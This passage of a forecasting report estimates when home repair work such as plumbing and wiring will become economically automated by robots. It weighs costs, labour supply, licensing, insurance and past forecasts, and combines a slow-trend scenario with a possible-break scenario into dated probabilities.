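Suppose AI guidance cuts the price of a human visit from $200 to $170. Under the earlier cost formula, the illustrative repair robot would then need about 660 jobs a year to break even, instead of 520. But the robot can use the same diagnostic software. If arriving with the right part halves its failure rate to 10%, it would break even at about 560 jobs a year.

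Guidance also makes some visits unnecessary. 24x7 reports that customers could resolve a third of service issues themselves. These are probably the easiest jobs, and the ones a robot would have done first. The general-purpose robot in the town of 5,000 households had 1,667 possible repairs a year. Losing a third of them would leave 1,111, and even if the robot did all of the remaining repairs, its cost per job would rise from $181 to about $193. If those repairs were harder and its failure rate also rose from 20% to 30%, the cost would be $213, more than the plumber charges.

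But each guided visit also produces a record of the photographs, the suspected fault, the steps taken and the part fitted. HUMXN has to pay for repairs to get its recordings, whereas a service firm gets these records from its ordinary work. Firms also want the records for their own reasons, such as preserving know-how. Walker, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI-First Field Service Operations*, warn that technicians are ageing and will take essential knowledge with them when they retire.

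The most useful entry in a service history may be the one made months later, recording whether the customer called again. Unlike a video of the visit, the history can link the repair to a leak the following spring, but it doesn't record how hard the plumber pulled. Such records should therefore help robots choose a repair much sooner than they help them carry it out. For seized or hidden parts, the effect that delays automation will probably be stronger for some years.

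### Pay, vacancies and displaced office workers

Official figures on the supply of repairers in the United States are mixed. The table draws on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, *General Maintenance and Repair Workers*, *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* and May 2025 pay figures. The plumbers' growth rate comes from Remarcable's *Skilled Trades Statistics for 2026*, which quotes the bureau, and their job and openings figures are from the previous year's edition.

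| | Electricians | Plumbers and pipefitters | General repairers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pay, May 2025 | $63,190 | $63,800 | $49,590 |
| Rise since May 2024 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Jobs | 821,000 | 504,500 | 1,621,800 |
| Projected growth, 2025–35 | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Openings a year | 72,700 | 44,000 | 148,700 |
| Usual training | 4–5 year apprenticeship | 4–5 year apprenticeship | up to a year on the job |

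Most of the openings replace people who leave. Electricians' employment should grow by only about 7,600 a year, so roughly nine in ten of their openings come from electricians retiring or changing careers.

Employers say they can't find enough people. Associated Builders and Contractors, an industry group, estimates that construction must attract 349,000 workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027, according to *Trade Career Outlook 2030*. Yet in the year to May 2025, median pay rose 3.0% across all occupations and less than half as much for electricians and plumbers. A severe shortage should have pushed their pay up faster. One year isn't much evidence, and hiring many low-paid apprentices lowers the median, but the figures fit a moderate shortage better than a severe one.

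In *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau assumes that the labour market will balance, so its method can't project an overall shortage. It also assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. The projected 9% growth for electricians is therefore almost no evidence of whether robots will be able to do their work by 2035.

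Displaced office workers could add to the supply of repairers. The bureau projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4%, by 2035. Recent losses look faster. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that employment in 17 occupations exposed to AI fell 1.6% in the year to May 2025. At that rate, those occupations would lose 15% of their jobs in a decade.

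If one in ten of the 752,100 moved into the three trades in the table, they would fill fewer than 3% of the openings over ten years, and wages would hardly change. If office losses were ten times as large and one in ten still moved, the newcomers would fill 28% of the openings, enough to enlarge the current workforce by about a quarter. Wages would drop by about 20% if employers hired 1% more people for each 1% fall in pay.

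This would affect general repair before the licensed trades, because a newcomer can start general repair work within months. Becoming an electrician or a plumber takes 8,000 to 10,000 hours of paid training, and the number of apprentices a firm can train is limited by how many experienced workers it has to teach them. AI guidance could shorten the training, unless licensing rules still require a fixed number of hours.

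Wages are only part of the price of a visit. If a plumber costs the firm $40 an hour including benefits, two hours of repair and driving account for $80 of the $200. A 20% fall in pay lowers the price to $184 and raises the robot's break-even point from 520 jobs a year to about 590. A 20% rise lowers it to about 470. Shortages of plumbers can have a bigger effect, because a fully booked firm can raise its prices without raising wages. At $300 a visit, the robot breaks even at about 310 jobs a year.

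Cheap labour from former office workers would delay repair robots less than people might expect, and a long shortage that raised prices would help them more. Neither would matter for a task that robots can't do, as strawberry growers found when they lost their bracero workers.

### Rules about who works and who signs

Legal rules affect robots very differently depending on whether they require a person to do the work or only to take responsibility for it.

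| Work | What the law asks of a person | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gas work in Britain | a competent person does it, for a business on the Gas Safe Register | human act |
| A new electrical circuit in an English home | a registered electrician certifies it, or a building inspector checks it | signatory |
| Plumbing or electrical firms in Germany | a master craftsman, or someone equally qualified, is technical manager | signatory |
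| Plumbing in most US states | a licensed plumber does or supervises it | varies |
| US aircraft maintenance | a certified mechanic does it, or supervises and is available in person | human act |

Nobody wrote these rules with robots in mind, so the labels are interpretations. The clearest case is the English electrical rule, which lets a householder with no qualifications install a circuit if a building inspector approves it. This suggests that a robot could install one too. Who does the work matters much more under gas law. British landlords must have gas appliances checked every year, and the individual who does the check must sign the record.

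The US Bureau of Labor Statistics says states and localities often require two to five years' experience and an exam before a plumber can work independently, and some issue a contractor's licence only to a master plumber. A master plumber who signs off on the work of a firm's plumbers might be able to do the same for its robots. But if a state required a licensed person to be present with a robot, as with an apprentice, the task could not count as economically automated.

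Requiring a licensed plumber only to sign off on the work adds little cost by comparison. If a plumber in an office spends 15 minutes checking photographs of each job, at $40 an hour, the robot's cost rises by $10 per job and its break-even point rises from 520 to about 570 jobs. Building codes can also add little cost, since they mostly specify how the finished pipe or cable must perform, and many American cities already accept some inspections by video. Like a plumber, the robot may have to leave the wall open until someone has inspected the work.

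Licensing doesn't cover all repair work. General repairers, who outnumber electricians and plumbers combined, do work that the bureau describes as not complex enough to need a licensed tradesperson. Many states also let owners do plumbing or wiring in their own homes, usually with a permit. No court seems to have decided whether that permission would extend to an owner's household robot.

### Insurance, liability and the front door

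A repair firm needs insurance in case its work causes a flood or fire, and an insurer has little basis for pricing that risk for a robot with no track record. Suppose a serious mistake costs $30,000. After 1,000 jobs without one, the insurer can be 95% confident only that serious mistakes happen in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 jobs. Charging for that upper limit would add $90 to each job and raise the break-even point from 520 jobs a year to 2,400. After 10,000 jobs without a serious mistake, the charge would fall to $9 and the break-even point to about 570. A large fleet could reach that record in a year or two, if the robots are reliable enough.

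Liability is harder to settle when several companies contributed to a mistake. A cracked pipe might be the fault of the robot's maker, the software supplier, the repair firm or a remote assistant who approved the wrong cut. From 9 December 2026, under new EU product liability rules that treat software as a product, a householder harmed by a defective robot won't have to prove that its maker was careless, but will still have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage. In the United States, liability depends on state law. A repair firm could simplify claims by promising to pay for any damage and then recovering the money from its suppliers.

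Customers also have to be willing to let a robot into their homes. They already let in plumbers they have never met, but a robot has cameras, and a remote helper may be watching through them. In 2020, test versions of the Roomba vacuum took pictures inside homes, including one of a woman on the toilet, and some later appeared on Facebook. Other customers may want a person to explain whether the rest of the pipe will last. Nobody has sold robot repair visits on a large scale, so we don't know how big a discount would overcome these objections. Waymo's passengers show that people can get used to trusting a machine with their safety, but they don't have to let the taxi into their homes.

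Much maintenance avoids the problem because the customer is an organisation. Only a fifth of general repairers work for property and rental businesses, and many of the rest work in factories, government buildings, hotels and hospitals. A hotel manager can send a robot into an empty room without asking a guest.

### What a large price advantage would change

If robot repairs became clearly cheaper than human repairs and at least as safe, customers' reluctance would probably fade within a few years for ordinary jobs, starting with landlords and offices. Insurers would base their terms on claims records. Rules that require a licensed person's signature would hardly slow robots, because one person could sign for many machines. This might keep some master plumbers well paid even after robots had taken over most plumbing work.

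Rules that require a person to perform a task are likely to last much longer. A legislature or safety regulator has to change them, and licensed workers have a strong interest in keeping them. Those workers also have a reasonable argument where a rare mistake can blow up a house or bring down an aircraft. In 1949 New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks, partly on safety grounds. The ban was still in force in 2025, decades after drivers almost everywhere else began filling their own. Oregon relaxed a similar ban only in 2023, after 72 years.

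Cost pressure can weaken even these licensing rules if neighbouring places drop them first without serious harm. A forecast for gas or aircraft repair should therefore add some years for legal delay, with the number varying by country. A forecast for unblocking a sink needs no such addition because anyone may legally do it.

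## Published forecasts and how earlier ones fared

Hardly anybody has published a date for the automation of repair, which a forecaster needs before adding a few years for legal delay. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that asked when AI would be able to "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home", given the same information about the house as a person would get and no further human input. Each person answered for only four of the 39 tasks, so wiring received about 250 estimates. Combined, these give a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years after the survey.

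The survey's date is for a demonstration, since a task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, whatever the cost. A new house also has open walls and new cable, so AI would probably be able to trace a fault through old wiring only later, and to do it for less than an electrician charges later still.

### What other forecasts measure

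Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has asked several related questions. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* covers employment in construction and cleaning. Two older Metaculus questions are *What percentage of the US workforce will be in building maintenance* (2022) and *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the best-known kind of AI date, from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In the table, "middle half" means the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the combined forecast.

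| Question | Who answered, and when | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the number of US construction workers, 2025–35 | 48 Metaculus forecasters, December 2026 | −0.7% | −16.3% to +11.6% |
| Change in the number of US janitors and cleaners, 2025–35 | 52 Metaculus forecasters, December 2026 | −2.8% | −16.8% to +6.8% |
| Share of the US workforce in building maintenance or construction trades in 2050 | 13 Metaculus forecasters, on a question opened in 2022 | 5.0% | 2.9% to 7.9% |
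| Humanoids sold worldwide for domestic tasks before 2031 | 17 Metaculus forecasters, late 2024 | 4.7 million | 1.6 to 11.3 million |
| Year when AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI experts, April–May 2026 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |

None of these questions is about whether machines will do repairs. Employment can rise while machines take over a task, and the wide range for construction has to cover a building boom as well as capable robots. The construction forecasters also disagree about the robots. In Metaculus' *Construction Workers*, Nathan Metzger sees a good chance that robots will be able to do all of these jobs by 2035. Yann Riviere expects chatbots to help a few people do without a plumber or an electrician, but thinks only robotics will matter much.

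Metaculus also asked what would happen to total US employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. Under that condition, the median forecast for the change by 2035 rises from −2.2% to +0.7%. So the forecasters seem to expect AI progress to eliminate about 3% of all jobs by then, which is hard to reconcile with robots taking over most physical work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question leaves out repair. To meet its definition, an AI system must beat 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Many published AI timelines also leave out repair, so a headline date of 2050 for human-level AI is not a forecast of when plumbing will be automated.

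Grace and colleagues asked about all work, including physical work, and got two very different answers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the 69-year gap. Smaller differences in wording also matter. On the question about every task, the answers of respondents who estimated the probability for given years implied a 50% date 34 years away, while the answers of those who estimated the year for given probabilities implied one 17 years away. The wiring estimate of 2040 combines both methods, so it could easily have been several years earlier or later.

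Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, estimated in 2026 that up to 20% of US jobs are at high risk of automation over the next decade or two. The firm reviewed more than 800 occupations and asked whether commercially viable technology could do most or all of the work (Jungco, 2026, *Economists Warn*). Transport and logistics had the largest share of jobs at high risk, about 60%, followed by manufacturing at 51%. The firm's economist Nico Palesch stresses that automation will be gradual and that not all of these jobs will disappear, so the figure is closer to an exposure score than a forecast. It is also hard to apply to repair, because a mechanic who mends conveyor belts may count as a manufacturing worker.

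Forecasts about household robots matter for repair because chores could justify buying a robot that could also do repairs. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) describes a study in which AI experts expected robots to be able to do 39% of domestic work by 2033. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects humanoids to reach homes only in the 2040s, after years in warehouses and factories. The two forecasts are compatible if robots can do many chores about ten years before most families want to buy one.

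### Robots have usually arrived late

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, notes that people have been hearing big promises about home robots since the 1960s (Corso 2026). In the 1980s Nolan Bushnell, a founder of Atari, started Androbot to sell personal robots, but the company soon failed. Moravec expected universal robots by 2010.

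Forecasts can also come true in a disappointing way. *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households* (Siegel, 2015) reported a Juniper Research prediction that more than one in ten American households would own a robot by 2020, up from fewer than one in 25 in 2015. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* puts ownership of robot vacuum cleaners at 15% of households, 24 years after the first successful models. Juniper's number may have been roughly right, or a few years early. Siegel asked at the time what those robots would do, and they have mostly cleaned floors.

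Researchers who weren't selling robots have also been too optimistic. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 25 machine-learning researchers gave a median chance of 50% that a robot could assemble IKEA furniture within five years, and 90% within ten. They answered in 2019 at the latest. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain still put flat-pack assembly at the lowest of their five levels. The missed five-year forecast is weak evidence of excessive optimism because it gave only even odds, but the 90% forecast now looks doubtful.

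Rodney Brooks, who thinks the robot industry is collecting the wrong data, has the most useful record because he published dated predictions in January 2018 and scores them every year. Most are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. The table is based on *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
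|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, he hopes) | still open |
| A robot finds its way around almost any US home, in a laboratory demonstration | 2026 | nobody has shown it |
| The same robot is on sale at a high price | 2030 | probably too optimistic |
| The same robot is affordable | 2035 | probably too optimistic |
| Robots in service carry parcels from a van to inside the front door | 2028 | will take a lot longer |

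The parcel robot is relevant to repair because a repair robot has to make the same trip with a toolbox. Brooks says he has seen no plausible demonstration of the parcel robot. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he also predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will stay "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though it may improve markedly.

Brooks judges that his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. This is fair, but a "no earlier than" prediction still counts as correct if the event never happens. A good score therefore shows that he was right to expect delay, but not how long the delay will be. He also admits that he didn't foresee language models. He had predicted only that some big new thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023.

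### AI has usually arrived early

Forecasts for AI software, by contrast, have mostly been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

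The 2023 survey of researchers seems to include a similar error. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Within about three years, AI had solved several less famous problems that had been open for decades, including some posed by Paul Erdős.

The researchers seem to have been wrong about the order of automation as well as its speed. They expected wiring (17 years) to come before routine publishable theorems (22) and long-standing problems (27). When they named occupations that would be among the last automated, the most common group was computing and mathematics, and neither repair nor construction was in the top five. Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox, which predicted that abstract work would be automated before plumbing, did better. I would therefore move the wiring date earlier, but by less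 than I would move the mathematics dates.

Repair needs both software and machines in people's houses, so neither the AI record nor the record of robot products is enough on its own. The AI record seems the better guide to when a robot will first understand an unfamiliar repair. The robot record is more relevant to when most customers will use such a robot, although many past promises about robots came from people raising money, which makes them a biased sample.

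### The argument for a sudden change

People who expect fast change think robotics is about to repeat software's record. GPT-6.2 Astra scored twice as high on XDOF's test as the model released two months before, the sort of jump that used to take years in robotics. General-purpose models provide much of the judgement that robots lacked. They can also write control programs and build simulations, so better AI should shorten the research behind new robots. Factories would then make robots in large numbers, and the cost of each would fall.

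In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Metzger considers it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. RethinkX's *15 Insights into Humanoid Robotics* forecasts that humanoid labour will start below $10 an hour and fall below $1 before 2035 and below $0.10 before 2045. To reach $1 by 2035, the cost would have to fall by more than 20% a year, compared with 3% a year in Anthropic's extrapolation. RethinkX argues that a tenfold cost advantage has always led to disruption.

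The rule is more convincing for a machine that does the whole job, as the car did when it replaced the horse. Under the earlier illustrative budget, even a free repair robot would have to do about 350 jobs a year to break even.

Physical testing limits how much AI can speed up the research. If AI makes a fraction *s* of a project *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

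Suppose developing a repair robot takes ten years, with 60% of the time spent on design, programming and analysis and the rest on trials with real pipes. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 years, and even if AI does it instantly, the project still takes four. A company can also shorten the trials by running more robots at once or testing more in simulation, but it still has to wait for slow leaks to show up. Data also limit progress, because recordings from warehouses help with repair only as far as the skills transfer.

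Production is another bottleneck. Riviere points out in the same Metaculus discussion that replacing seven million workers takes a lot of robots. If Chinese firms made 150,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, they would make 2.4 million in 2030 and about 4.7 million over the five years. Doubling for that long would be remarkable. Brooks calls SpaceX's growth in Falcon 9 launches, 38% a year for eight years, very high for any complex technology. At that rate, the five-year total would be about 1.6 million. The United States alone has almost three million electricians, plumbers and general repairers, and warehouses would get robots before those trades did.

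A shortage of parts may limit robot production before assembly capacity does. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on the magnets used in motors were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus robot. Robots that can pull hard on a wrench need strong motors and gears, which have fewer mass-market suppliers than cameras or batteries do.

Building a robot also doesn't guarantee that it will be used. Prof G Media reports that less than 10% of the humanoids made in the previous year went into real-world use, with universities buying most of the rest for research. Even obsolete jobs take time to disappear. A forecaster quoted in the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* notes that the number of American photo-processing workers took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half, although digital cameras had already made their work largely unnecessary. That change didn't require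 sending machines into people's homes, as automating home maintenance would.

These bottlenecks make it unlikely that robots will do most repairs within five years, even if the research goes very well. They are much weaker reasons to expect a forty-year delay, because factories can expand and suppliers can enter the market. But robots' inability to feel a screw thread give could hold repair back until that problem is solved.

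### Combining a trend with a possible break

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the slow record and the fast argument. They can estimate a date under each and weight the two by how likely each seems. If *w* is the chance of a break from the trend, the chance that machines have taken over a task by year *t* is

*P*(*t*) = *w* × *F*(*t*) + (1 − *w*) × *S*(*t*)

where *F* is the chance by that year if the break happens and *S* is the chance if it doesn't.

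In the example of replacing old kitchen taps in the United States, the break means that by the end of 2036 a company is selling a general-purpose robot that can do most household repairs in homes it hasn't seen before. Metzger might give that better than even odds, and Brooks almost none. The estimate in this report is 40%.

The slow case is based on Legate-Yang and Massenkoff's finding that robots become able to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year. Robots can do a job before they can do it more cheaply than people, so the example uses a 1.5% chance each year that tap replacement becomes economically automated. The chance that this has happened after *t* years is *S* = 1 − 0.985ᵗ. The fast-case figures are guesses that allow time for factories, insurers and customers to catch up.

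| By the end of | If the break happens | If the trend continues | Combined, with a 40% chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 20% | 14% | 16% |
| 2046 | 80% | 26% | 48% |
| 2056 | 95% | 36% | 60% |
| 2066 | 98% | 45% | 66% |

The combined forecast reaches 50% probability in about 2048. The fast case has a median of about 2041 and the slow case 2072. The combined median is earlier than the weighted average of those dates, about 2060, because the fast case puts most of its probability before 2046, while the slow case spreads its own over a century. The middle half of the combined forecast runs from about 2039 to 2085.

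The result depends heavily on *w*, the chance of a break. At 20% the median moves to about 2058, and at 60% to about 2044. The test on seized joints from demolished houses would be good evidence to choose in advance for revising *w*. Suppose a robot has a 70% chance of matching a plumber by 2031 if the break is coming, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If a robot passes, the chance of a break rises from 40% to 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.06), or 82%, and the chance that machines replace most taps by 2046 rises to about 70%. If no robot has passed by 2031, the chance of a break drops to 18%, and the chance of replacement by 2046 drops to about 36%.
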